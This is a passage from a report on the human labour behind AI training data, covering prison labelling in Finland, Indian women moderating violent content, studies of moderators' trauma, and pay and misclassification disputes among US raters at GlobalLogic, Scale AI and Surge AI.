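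The usual alternatives to data labelling are undemanding. A prison counsellor told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that when putting screws in boxes, you can "check your brain at the door". The women labelling for Vainu sat in silent concentration and sometimes asked each other for help. Staff often talked about one woman from an ethnic minority who had never used a computer. She came to enjoy the news articles and liked saying that she had helped to create AI.

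These accounts come from officials. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein interviewed Vainu's representatives and prison staff, but the pandemic closed the prisons before they could talk to prisoners. They call the work "aspirational", and observe that the hopes were mainly those that professionals held for the prisoners. They conclude that the scheme was not simply exploitation, because staff knew the workers as people and asked whether the work was good for them, which platforms don't do. The researchers were not entirely detached, since the prison service cited their research proposal when it tried to keep Vainu. They later began to study the Metroc scheme, and planned to observe the work and speak to the prisoners doing it.

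Robin's answers to Min are a rare account from a prisoner, although the prison service passed on the questions and translated the replies. Robin found the work "boring" and did it to pass the time and earn money, but also learned what AI is and gained some routine in everyday life. Satu Rahkila, who coordinates the scheme, says most prisoners who tried it wanted to continue.

Prisoners may learn little from such simple questions. In September 2023, Chang reported on the labour law blog OnLabor a worry that the work builds no skills. Rahkila explains that, under the security rules, Vainu's laptops could open only the company's labelling application. A prisoner could get used to a keyboard this way, but could not practise applying for a job or using an online bank. However, reading short texts closely may help someone who struggled at school, and some of Metroc's labellers went on to take an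 online course about AI.

Other activities may teach prisoners more than labelling does. Prisoners can study for vocational qualifications and take short courses in digital skills, and the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Work and studies* says their certificates do not show that they studied in prison. At Hämeenlinna, every cell already has a laptop. For *Digital Inclusion in Finnish Smart Prison*, Järveläinen and Rantanen (2026) interviewed 12 women in a prison equipped this way and found that some still lacked the skills or motivation to use digital services. Labelling probably adds more in the men's closed prisons, where most laptops are shared and staff control access. A plan to equip more prisons in the same way as Hämeenlinna has stalled for lack of money.

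No published study follows the labellers after release to see whether they find work or reoffend less. They are unlikely to continue in the same occupation, because the companies came to prisons when so few people outside would do this work for that pay. Sama's trial in Nairobi is another reason for caution, since training without a job referral produced no clear gain there. Labelling may well be a better way to spend three hours than packing screws, but the evidence that it prepares anyone for a job is much weaker.

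### Consent and the Forced Labour Convention

The ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930, which Finland ratified in 1936, defines forced labour as work that a person is made to do under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. It exempts work that follows from a court conviction only if the work meets two conditions. A public authority must supervise and control the work, and the state must not hire the prisoner out to a private company or place the prisoner at the company's disposal, so supervision by prison officers is not enough on its own.

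A private company can still use prisoners who truly volunteer, because voluntary work falls outside the definition of forced labour. The ILO's Committee of Experts, which reviews how countries apply the Convention, asks for formal, free and informed consent. Because prisoners have few alternatives, it also looks at whether their conditions, including pay, social security and safety, are close to those of jobs outside prison. It may also count other benefits, such as skills the prisoner can use after release.

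The Finnish schemes meet the condition about public supervision. It is less clear whether the state placed prisoners at the companies' disposal. The companies never employed the prisoners, and Vainu knew them only by a code, so the prison service arguably sold finished labels rather than labour. But the companies supplied the computers, designed the tasks and received all the output. The Committee has applied the rule to work for private companies inside state prisons, so the schemes' legality probably depends on the prisoners' consent.

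Much of the evidence on consent is favourable. Robin chose the work out of interest as well as for money. Prisoners could do something else for a similar allowance, and nobody withheld pay from slow workers. The prisoners also knew which company would use the labels and why, unlike the Syrian labeller in Sofia who feared she was helping to build weapons.

Officials most wanted to reach prisoners who can't join a workshop or do physical work. These prisoners' consent is weaker because their only alternative to labelling data may be a day in a cell with nothing to do. It is also unclear whether prisoners formally consent to working for a private company or only pick an activity from the prison's list.

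The schemes fall furthest short on pay. An allowance worth €1.54 an hour does not resemble a free worker's wage, even counting the free board. Puolakka defends the rate by saying that labellers get exactly what other prisoners get, and that paying them six times as much as kitchen workers would cause resentment. However, the Convention gives a reason to treat labellers differently from kitchen workers, because their work serves a private company rather than the prison.

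A proper wage would not have cost much. If all 12 of Metroc's original workstations had been in use for three hours a day, 250 days a year, raising pay from €1.54 to €10 an hour would have cost about €76,000 a year before employers' contributions. Metroc might respond to a higher wage by giving more of the labelling to its own staff, who already do some of it, and the prisoners would then lose an activity that some of them like. If Metroc paid a higher price, the prison service could also set aside part of it for all working prisoners, but this would not bring the labellers' own pay up to the standard.

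Most of these prisoners could do something else instead, so calling the work "forced labour" is misleading. Still, Finland's compliance with the Convention is open to question as long as a private company benefits from work at this rate of pay.

### Labelling in prisons elsewhere

Documented cases outside Finland are very hard to find. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) also uses a Finnish start-up as its example of prisoners who label data. The general claim that the AI industry relies on incarcerated workers therefore rests mainly on two small schemes in one country. If two prisoners shared each of Metroc's 12 original workstations, 24 people would label data a day. Finland has about 3,900 prisoners, around 950 of them foreign nationals, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland considers sending prisoners abroad to ease overcrowding* (2026), so even a large expansion would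 produce only a small workforce. Tuukka Lehtiniemi told Min that developers who need a lot of Finnish data will have to look elsewhere.

Other schemes may have gone unreported. Penal Reform International found that many countries cannot reliably say how many prisoners work, let alone what they do. However, labelling requires computers, which most prisons restrict, and companies that need English or Spanish can already find cheap labour online.

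A scheme like Finland's could be much worse in a country with weaker protections. In the United States, which has not ratified the 1930 Convention, most prisons make work compulsory, and prisoners lack the wage and safety protections of other workers, according to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation. A researcher at Human Rights Watch told Wired that the Finnish scheme could set a precedent for giving prisoners traumatic material to label. Lehtiniemi replies in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?* that Finnish prison rules would not allow it. Officials reviewed the content before they accepted Vainu's work, and considered violent or pornographic material unacceptable.

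His reply is convincing for Finland, but it depends on rules that other countries may not have. Oğuz Alyanak, who co-wrote the Fairwork study of Humans in the Loop, adds that a strictly regulated place can also keep workers' problems out of public view. Finnish authorities say other European countries have already asked them for advice on the scheme.

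## Women in India who label violent and sexual material, and the evidence on psychological injury

Thousands of women in India are paid to look at the kind of violent and pornographic material that Finnish prison officials refused on prisoners' behalf. Many of them work at home in small towns and villages. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* retells a Guardian investigation of their work, published in February 2026. Software flags images and videos that may break a platform's rules, and the women decide whether they do. Their decisions also train AI systems, so the women are labellers as well as moderators.

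### What the women were told, and what they watched

Monsumi Murmu, 26, works on the veranda of her home in a village in Jharkhand, one of the few spots with a mobile signal. She reviews at least 800 images and videos of violence and sexual abuse a day, which would leave at most 36 seconds for each, on average, in an eight-hour shift. She earns about 20,000 rupees a month, a little over $200.

Raina Singh had planned to become a teacher, but at 24 she took a job from her home town, Bareilly, with a contractor for a global technology platform. It paid about 35,000 rupees a month. For six months she checked short text messages for scams. The contractor then moved her, without notice, to a project linked to an adult entertainment site, where she had to find and remove child sexual abuse material. When she complained, her manager told her, "This is God's work – you're keeping children safe."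 Later she and six colleagues had to sort pornography, hour after hour. When she raised concerns, the company replied that this work was data annotation, as her contract specified.

The company may have been right on paper. Priyam Vadaliya, who researches data labour, told the Guardian that employers hire people under vague job titles, and that workers learn what the job is only after signing a contract and starting training. The advertising is no more informative. BehanBox's *The Grey World Of Data Workers* (2025) describes an influencer who advertises part-time work on a phone as suitable for students, new graduates and housewives, and promises 100,000 rupees a month, five times what Murmu earns.

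Women make up half or more of this workforce, according to the Guardian. Companies see them as reliable, attentive to detail and "more likely to accept home-based or contract work", a phrase quoted in The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*. An industry report cited in FiftyTwo's *Human Touch* found that over 80 per cent of Indian annotators come from rural, semi-rural or underserved backgrounds. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) adds that contractors compete fiercely on labour costs, and that educated women take the work because formal jobs are disappearing. Companies therefore seek out women with few alternatives, but the documented reasons are cost and flexibility, not a wish for workers who will keep quiet.

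### Why leaving or asking for help is hard

For the first few months, Murmu could not sleep, and she saw the images in her dreams. Later they stopped shocking her. "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank," she said. She still has the dreams on some nights. Singh began to feel disgusted by the idea of sex and withdrew from her partner. A year after she left the job, the thought of sex could still make her nauseous.

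Murmu's mother sits with her on the bad nights, but Murmu was afraid to explain the job to her family. She thought that if they understood it, they would make her stop earning and get married, like other girls in the village. Asking for help could therefore mean losing the income that gives her some say over her own life. The job offers a rare chance to earn a wage without moving to a city. With four months left on her contract, she worried more about finding another job than about the work itself.

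Secrecy agreements make this isolation worse. The Week reports that they often stop women from telling friends or family what they see, and that a breach can lead to dismissal or legal action. Employers have some reason for secrecy, since the material can include users' private posts and the client's unpublished rules. Protecting that information doesn't require a worker to hide her symptoms, but a woman who isn't sure what the agreement forbids may not tell even a doctor about them. *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a study by the labour rights organisation Equidem, found that secrecy agreements kept workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines from seeking care.

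The Guardian asked eight Indian labelling and moderation companies about psychological support. Two said they provided it, and the others said the work was not demanding enough to require mental health care. That answer is not credible from a company whose staff look at child abuse, though it could be true of one whose staff mark road signs. Where support exists, workers have to ask for it, and Vadaliya points out that people from remote or marginalised backgrounds may not have the words for what they are experiencing.

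Employers also face little legal pressure. India's labour laws do not formally recognise psychological harm, according to the Guardian. Wolters Kluwer's *OSH, Mental Health & Content Moderation in India* describes safety rules for particular sectors, such as factories, mines and docks, and argues for similar protection for moderators' mental health.

### How common the injuries are

In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and other doctors at a hospital in Barcelona report a case of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in a moderator. People with PTSD relive a trauma in unwanted memories, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on alert. The case shows that moderators can develop PTSD, but it is much harder to establish how often they do. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told the Guardian she had yet to see evidence that any moderator escapes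 psychological harm.

The best-known figure comes from Kenya, where a psychiatric evaluation found severe PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, who submitted the diagnoses in their lawsuits against Meta and its contractors. A diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, and this many seriously ill people from one workforce is alarming. But people who are ill have more reason to sue, and claimants have a financial interest in the result. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation as covering 140 moderators, which would mean that nearly everyone examined received the diagnosis. No survey has found a rate close to that, so the figure doesn't show how common severe PTSD is among moderators in general.

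Equidem interviewed 113 workers between August and October 2024, including 42 at Meta's subcontractors, 24 at ByteDance's and 17 at OpenAI's. They described insomnia, hair loss, depression and suicidal thoughts, and one had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur and the conditions in which they occur, but without a comparison group they can't show how much more common the symptoms are among moderators than among other young workers in the same cities.

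GIZ lists much the same symptoms in its 2026 report and says that specialised care is extremely limited. GIZ based the report on existing research and consultations rather than its own survey. Vadaliya contributed to the report, so its agreement with the Guardian is not entirely independent.

Four studies measured psychological distress with questionnaires. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) used an anonymous online survey, and *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) repeated much of that survey inside a single company. Both used the CORE-10, ten questions about distress in the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. Abdelkadir and colleagues gave the same questions to moderators in Africa. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used separate questionnaires for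 PTSD and depression, and trained clinical interviewers also examined a small group in Seattle.

| Study | Sample | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188 moderators who answered the distress questions; Europe the largest group | 35% with moderate to severe distress | Published norms |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one entertainment company, mostly in Asia | 24% with moderate to severe distress | The earlier survey |
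| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries | 55% with severe or moderate-to-severe distress | Published results from other regions |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 moderators, 69% of them South Asian | 26% above the cut-off for PTSD, 48.5% for depression | Rates in the general population |
| Gauthier and colleagues, Seattle | 19 moderators, interviewed by clinicians | 1 with current PTSD, 3 with a current mood disorder | 26 data labellers and technical support staff, none with either |

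The proportion of moderators counted as distressed depends heavily on the cut-off used. In the survey by Spence and colleagues, based on the same set of answers, 35 per cent of moderators had moderate to severe distress, 48 per cent had scores associated with clinical depression, and 53 per cent scored above the cut-off between clinical and non-clinical groups. The African survey may divide the scale slightly differently, so its 55 per cent is not strictly comparable with these figures.

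Surveys can also overstate the rate of illness if people who are ill are more likely to reply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 moderators are ill, and 20 per cent of them answer a survey about mental health, but only 10 per cent of the rest do. The replies then come from 40 people who are ill and 80 who are not, which gives a rate of 33 per cent instead of 20. An anonymous survey that spreads through social media is open to this error. Spence and DeMarco largely avoided it, because 80 per cent of the company's moderators replied, and they found a lower rate of distress. But their respondents were also younger and newer to the job, and only 29 per cent saw distressing material every day, so selection may explain only part of the difference. The respondents' average score of 10.7 was still more than twice the 4.7 that earlier research found in the general population.

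Surveys of current staff can instead underestimate harm because they miss people who became too ill to continue. Abdelkadir and colleagues found more distress among former moderators than current ones. They interpret this as lasting injury, which is plausible, but the worst affected may have been the first to leave, and losing a job is itself distressing. Their comparison of platforms has the same problem. They placed 78 per cent of Meta's moderators and 47 per cent of TikTok's in the two most distressed groups, but all the Meta respondents had left the job, because the researchers feared that recruiting current ones would expose them to scrutiny, while more than half of the TikTok respondents were still working.

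Questionnaires also identify many more people than a clinician would diagnose. In Seattle, 5 of the 19 moderators scored above the cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. If the same ratio held for the international sample, its rate would fall from 26 to about 5 per cent, though 19 people are far too few for a reliable correction. Moderators were reported to be eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this was based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group, and the difference had disappeared three months later. More strikingly, 11 of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 7 of the 26 people in the comparison group. Nobody had examined the moderators before they started the job, so some of these episodes may have happened earlier. Microsoft funded the research but had no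 role in its design or analysis.

Together, the surveys make it very likely that moderators are more distressed than most people, but they contradict Miceli's stronger claim. About a quarter of the moderators at the entertainment company scored in the healthy range. Half of those who had moved there from customer support said their wellbeing had improved, perhaps because the company had designed a support service for moderators.

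None of these samples closely resembles the women in the Guardian's investigation. Gauthier and colleagues' international sample is the closest, but 72 per cent of its members were men, 81 per cent had degrees, and they spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. Murmu probably spends longer. Spence and colleagues found more distress among women than men, which is another reason to suspect that the rate is higher among home-based women in India than in these surveys.

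### What carries over to text labelling and safety testing

The American manual that defines PTSD recognises repeated exposure at work to the details of traumatic events, including through electronic media. Gauthier and colleagues counted people who review text as moderators but did not report results for them separately from those for people who watch videos, so the percentages can't be applied directly to someone who reads violent passages for a language model.

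Individual accounts show that text can cause harm. One of the Sama labellers who read passages for OpenAI had recurring visions afterwards. In *The hidden health dangers of data labeling in AI development*, Arroyave Bernal (2024) interviewed labellers in Colombia whom humanitarian schemes had placed in AI work. Many labellers there are migrants who may have suffered xenophobic abuse themselves, yet some of their projects involved identifying xenophobic posts. One labeller described having to stay neutral about disturbing tweets because a label influenced by feeling would be a bad one. A moderator angered by a cruel post can at least remove it, whereas a labeller has to suppress the anger and choose from the client's list of labels.

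Labellers who never see such material appear to be at much lower risk. The interviewers found no PTSD in the Seattle comparison group, which consisted of labellers and support staff who did not expect distressing content.

Unlike moderators, red-teamers have to think up harmful requests themselves, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* explains. When the model complies, they document the result, judge how dangerous it is and start again. Inventing an abuser's questions all day could be harder to stop thinking about than judging somebody else's post, or it could be easier because the tester knows what is coming. In 2024 four of Meta's red-teamers asked an audience at the DEF CON hacker convention to "be kind to your red teams!" Gauthier and colleagues reasonably expect risks like those of moderation wherever testers face repeated exposure, pressure and weak support, but their study did not examine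 red-teamers.

More labellers may have to do this kind of work in future. As software takes over routine tagging, the tasks left for people increasingly involve hate speech, trauma or simulated attacks, according to *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025).

### How exposure, quotas, secrecy and insecurity may combine

People can learn fear by watching what happens to others, and the brain's fear circuits respond even when the viewer is in no danger. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that moderation can lead to trauma in this way. Their international respondents had an average of 13 unwanted memories of work in two weeks. The distress caused by the worst memory predicted PTSD symptoms better than the number of memories did, which suggests that the chance to recover between shocks may matter as much as the number of shocks.

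Quotas reduce that chance. Workers in Colombia and Kenya told Equidem that they had 7 to 12 seconds for each case and reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so 7 to 12 seconds is probably the time allowed for a decision rather than the average pace. Where bonuses depend on such targets, pausing after a bad video can reduce a worker's pay. Spence and colleagues found more distress among moderators who felt bad about taking breaks.

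In the same survey, moderators who saw distressing material daily were more distressed than those who saw it less than monthly, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for breaks, supportive colleagues and feedback about the value of the work. Good working conditions may protect people from the content. But distress can also make people feel guilty about breaks and cut off from colleagues, in which case the adjustment removes part of the content's effect from the estimate. Companies could easily misuse the result to claim that the material is harmless when working conditions are good, which it does not show.

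Secrecy may also take away a source of relief. In the international sample, moderators scored 0.39 points lower on a 0-to-27 depression scale for each additional person they had told about the job. The Seattle study found no such link, and depressed people may talk to fewer people anyway, so the effect of secrecy is uncertain.

Insecurity keeps people in the job after symptoms begin. Some of the 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed were migrants struggling with expired work permits. Murmu's contract was about to end, and her family might stop her from working. These workers had to return to the queue the morning after their first nightmares, when someone with savings could have taken a month off. These conditions plausibly make each other worse, but no study has followed moderators from before their first day, which would be the best way to test this.

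### Which protections work

Honest warnings would be the least expensive way to protect workers. Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people in universities and companies who design sensitive tasks for crowdworkers, to find out why warnings are so often missing. The designers had no common standard for what counts as harmful, so they relied on their own judgment. The wording of their warnings varied widely, and they often learned that a task had hurt someone only afterward, from indirect signs. Many also saw a conflict between disclosing risks and getting good data, presumably because a warning can change who accepts a task and how they answer.

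Platforms and employers encouraged ethical gestures but rarely held anyone to account for leaving out a content warning. Prolific, a platform that many researchers use, asks task designers whether a study contains disturbing material. Amazon Mechanical Turk can restrict tasks by age or qualification. Qian and colleagues conclude that responsibility is divided so widely that nobody clearly holds it, and they recommend shared rules and built-in tools instead of leaving the decision to each designer.

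Singh's work changed after six months, so a warning before hiring would not have been enough. She would also have needed a new warning each time she was transferred, and the right to refuse the transfer without losing her job.

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, tells applicants about the content and uses a psychological test to screen out people it considers unsuited to the work. It then offers resilience training during paid hours. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 TaskUs moderators, a fifth of them in India. On a scale from 10 to 50, average traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 among those surveyed after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly.

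These figures are encouraging, but they do not show that the training works. TaskUs employed all the researchers, the study had no control group, and only 131 people remained at the last survey. Those 131 had started with an average score of 20.2, which implies an average of about 21.8 for the other 180, so the people who remained were slightly healthier from the beginning. Savio and colleagues say it would be unethical to deny some moderators the training. They suggest comparing different programmes instead, which would produce much better evidence while still supporting everyone.

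The evidence for limiting exposure is more indirect. At the entertainment company, moderators who saw distressing material daily scored more than four points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly group scored about the same as those who saw it less often. If exposure caused the difference, spacing out the worst material could help considerably. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of the number of hours per day spent on such material, but most of their respondents already spent four hours or less. Neither study identifies a safe limit.

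Rotation is based on the same reasoning, and these studies did not test it either. It has to give people a real rest, which Gauthier and colleagues think should last weeks or months. Moving Singh from child abuse material to pornography did not provide that rest.

Blurring has better experimental support. Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurred or filtered images caused fewer negative feelings without slowing the work. Greyscale pictures and muted sound are similar measures. These measures help people who can recognise a violation without seeing every detail, but a labeller has to read a violent story to judge it. Cheerful distractions are less promising. In one experiment, moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported more stress.

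Counselling on the job probably does some good. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used the company's service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but no less general distress. The comparison may understate the benefit, because people who feel worse have more reason to seek help. About 61 per cent said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40 per cent thought it had improved their mental health. But 31 per cent had at least some doubt that it was confidential, and they were more distressed than the others. A counsellor who does not report to the employer would be an obvious improvement, as would time to attend. Equidem reports that some supervisors threatened workers who took more than an hour and a half of wellbeing breaks a week.

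Support after the job has the weakest evidence. None of these studies tested it, although Singh's symptoms and the distress of former moderators in Africa suggest a need for it. Equidem proposes a global recovery fund for injured workers. To run one, clients and contractors would have to record what each worker viewed and for how long, including people who worked from home through a subcontractor.

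## Raters and labellers in the United States

Labellers in the United States earn far more than most of those described so far, who live where wages are low, jobs are scarce or the law gives them little protection. But many Americans also wait for tasks without pay, lose their accounts without explanation and work for a client that denies being their employer, so part of the problem comes from how clients buy the work.

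### What 160 labellers told a union

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted from April to July 2025. AWU-CWA is a union for staff and contractors at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. The union announced the results that September, during its campaign for better pay at one of the companies involved (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). In the introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA told respondents that one aim was to support organisations that build "worker power".

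The union tested the questions on its own members, then circulated the survey on social media and through workers' networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to see and answer it, so its percentages may not hold for American labellers in general. The results also contain slips, such as giving the share of independent contractors as 23 per cent in one place and 19 in another, but errors of this size don't change the overall findings.

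| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Median pay overall was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. The median for all American jobs is about $24 an hour. The contractors' figure comes from only 21 people. Contractors also have to pay the employer's share of payroll taxes.

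Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent received pay for time without tasks. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce the effective hourly pay of a worker with the median wage and hours from $15 to $11.76.

That is well above the federal minimum wage of $7.25, but many states set a higher one. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the outsourcing company Telus, earned $14 an hour in Missouri when the state minimum was $13.75. He was paid for 29 hours a week, so little more than half an hour of unpaid waiting each week would put his effective pay below the minimum. Of the 22 respondents who had calculated their effective hourly pay, 73 per cent believed it had been below the minimum wage for some period. This share is probably too high for the whole group, because people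 who suspect they are underpaid are more likely to calculate their effective pay.

Fifty-six per cent of contractors received no pay for training, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees, and 53 per cent of all respondents received no pay for qualification tests. A labeller can pass such a test and then find that the project has no work.

Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months, until a manager intervened, and received what looked like an automated reply from the support team. Another worker described a colleague whose account disappeared with close to $1,000 in it, and who waited two years to get it back. Oskarina Fuentes had a similar problem with Appen in Colombia.

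Only 23 per cent of the workers surveyed had health insurance through their employer, and 62 per cent said their employer offered no mental health support, although many had to view disturbing material. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Social benefits make clickwork unattractive in Finland, but some Americans who do this work need benefits to get by.

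Respondents liked working from home and choosing their hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. A third reported a disability, and only three of the 42 disabled workers who answered a question about adjustments to their job had received one. One contractor had left a campus job after catching COVID three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania labels while her daughter plays and naps, because she could not afford childcare. This flexibility helps workers, but depending on it weakens their bargaining position, because a person who can't work outside the home has few other employers to choose from.

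AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. This overstates the similarity in pay, since $15 an hour is 12 times the Egyptian average of $1.22, and lower prices in Egypt offset only part of the difference. The comparison is much fairer for unpaid time, unexplained suspensions and secrecy.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, has long supplied Google with people who rate search results. In 2023 it added a group called "super raters" for Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The raters, many of whom have advanced degrees, edit, rewrite and test answers from Gemini and from AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results.

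Their pay depended heavily on who had hired them. Some super raters earned up to $32 an hour, while others did similar work through subcontractors for as little as $18, according to Android Headlines' summary of a Wired investigation. The Nation (2025) reports that subcontracted workers received about two thirds of their colleagues' wages after the staffing agencies took their cut. At least seven such agencies supplied workers to GlobalLogic. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest that GlobalLogic may use several agencies to make them bid against each other on labour costs.

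Benefits varied too. Agencies gave temporary staff no paid holidays, and gave contractors no paid sick leave either. GlobalLogic classified one rater, Levario, as temporary for a year, so he got no paid time off. He later got a small raise with a promotion, but 70 per cent of the others promoted got no raise.

Raters also worked under time pressure. Each task had an "average estimated time", and one fact-checker employed by the subcontractor Digitive had five minutes for each. Another Digitive worker recalled a manager warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job." Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, said that managers told people who didn't know something to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research, which in effect meant using Gemini to help evaluate Google's own models.

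Google made a related change in late 2024. It had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but now wanted them to rate the parts they understood. Both practices produce more ratings per hour, but probably worse ones. Across all the companies in the union's survey, more than half of the workers given estimated times for tasks said the estimates were often too short for accurate work, so users of the finished product also have an interest in longer limits.

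The dispute over pay became public in February 2025. Levario had circulated a union survey about pay and benefits, and GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on "social spaces", the online channels where its remote staff talked to each other. Fortune (2025) reports that the union filed a complaint accusing the company of illegally silencing discussion of working conditions. According to the workers, GlobalLogic later banned these channels during working hours and fired several of its most vocal critics.

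*Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (HR Grapevine, 2025) reports that more than 200 contractors, including Lauzon, lost their jobs without warning in August. At least two former contractors complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right to organise, that they had lost their jobs for speaking out. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for employment and working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Wired.

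The timing supports the charge of retaliation, especially for people who had organised openly. Retaliation is less convincing as an explanation for all 200 dismissals, because hundreds of raters had already lost their jobs in the first months of the year. Automation is another possible cause. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* reports that internal documents indicate efforts to automate rating with data from the human raters. But a smaller need for raters would not explain why the company chose particular people. To determine why, the board would have to compare the dismissed raters with those who stayed.

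Other contractors for Google have won better terms. In 2023 a group of search raters who had earned as little as $10 an hour got a raise to $14. A year later the union negotiated a contract for Google Help workers at Accenture. It guarantees six weeks' severance pay and 30 days' notice of layoffs, compared with the six days' notice that Sama's staff in Nairobi had. It also bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. American labellers whom a company treats as self-employed can't get such a contract as easily as employees can, because federal law on collective bargaining does not cover independent contractors.

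### Misclassification and California's test

Employers in the United States must pay employees a minimum wage and overtime and insure them against injury at work, but they owe independent contractors none of this. In a case against WorkWhile, an app that supplies shift workers, the City of San Francisco also lists paid sick leave, family leave, and health and safety protections among the rights that misclassified workers lose. A labelling company that uses contractors saves these costs and doesn't have to pay workers when there are no tasks.

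Some people who label data really are in business for themselves. A translator who has a dozen clients, sets her own prices and sends an invoice for each job fits that description. To tell such people from employees, California uses the "ABC test". King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains that the law presumes every worker to be an employee unless the company proves all three of these conditions:

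- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

Companies often point out that labellers choose their own hours. That helps with condition A, though much less if software times every task and takes screenshots. It doesn't help with condition B, which is very hard for a company that sells labelled data to meet. Many labellers would also fail condition C. More than half of the union's respondents had another job, but having a second job, such as an evening shift at a shop, is not the same as running an independent labelling business.

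Federal wage law and the laws of many other states base a worker's status on a balance of several factors instead of requiring proof of all three conditions. The same person could therefore be an employee in California and a contractor in another state.

Employees can claim the minimum wage without first proving that they are employees, but employee status would not solve every problem. Part-time employees had the lowest median pay in the union's survey, and many employees waited for tasks without pay. A company that had to pay for waiting time might schedule fixed shifts and hire fewer people, which would hurt labellers who rely on flexible hours.

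### The suits against Scale AI and Surge AI

Steve McKinney, who had worked for Scale AI's platform Outlier, sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that the company recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay or refuse it, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). In his complaint, McKinney called Scale's control "Orwellian" and said that software took periodic screenshots, that the company deducted pay when tasks exceeded its time estimates, and that it moved workers to lower-paid projects without notice.

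Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million after mediation by a retired judge. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale as contributors while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, including those who worked through the staffing firm HireArt. The court has given it preliminary approval but has not yet decided whether the terms are fair.

King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in similar cases, thinks Scale settled partly because the ABC test is hard for companies to meet. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Scale still denies liability, and a settlement does not establish that its labellers are employees.

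If 10,000 people claim and lawyers receive a third of the fund, the average payment would be about $830. By comparison, Meta had paid roughly $14 billion for its stake in Scale. Labellers in Nairobi or Ohio who did identical tasks for Scale get nothing from the California fund. King & Siegel does not mention any requirement that Scale treat labellers as employees in future. San Francisco obtained such a promise from another gig company, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*.

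Chloe Agape sued Scale and HireArt in May 2025. She was first a contractor, then an hourly employee and then a salaried one, and says the work was similar throughout. Gazetteer SF reports that the federal Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of Scale on the day she filed the suit. That left private lawsuits as the main legal pressure on the company over wages. It is unclear whether McKinney's settlement also covers any of Agape's claims.

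Later that month, the law firm behind McKinney's case sued Surge AI, whose clients include Meta and OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports the allegation that Surge gained a "major windfall in labor costs" by deliberately classifying employees as contractors. The complaint also accuses Surge of closely controlling how and when people work, and of not paying them for the extensive training and tests required before they can start a project. Dzieza writes in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that both problems were already common across the industry two years earlier.

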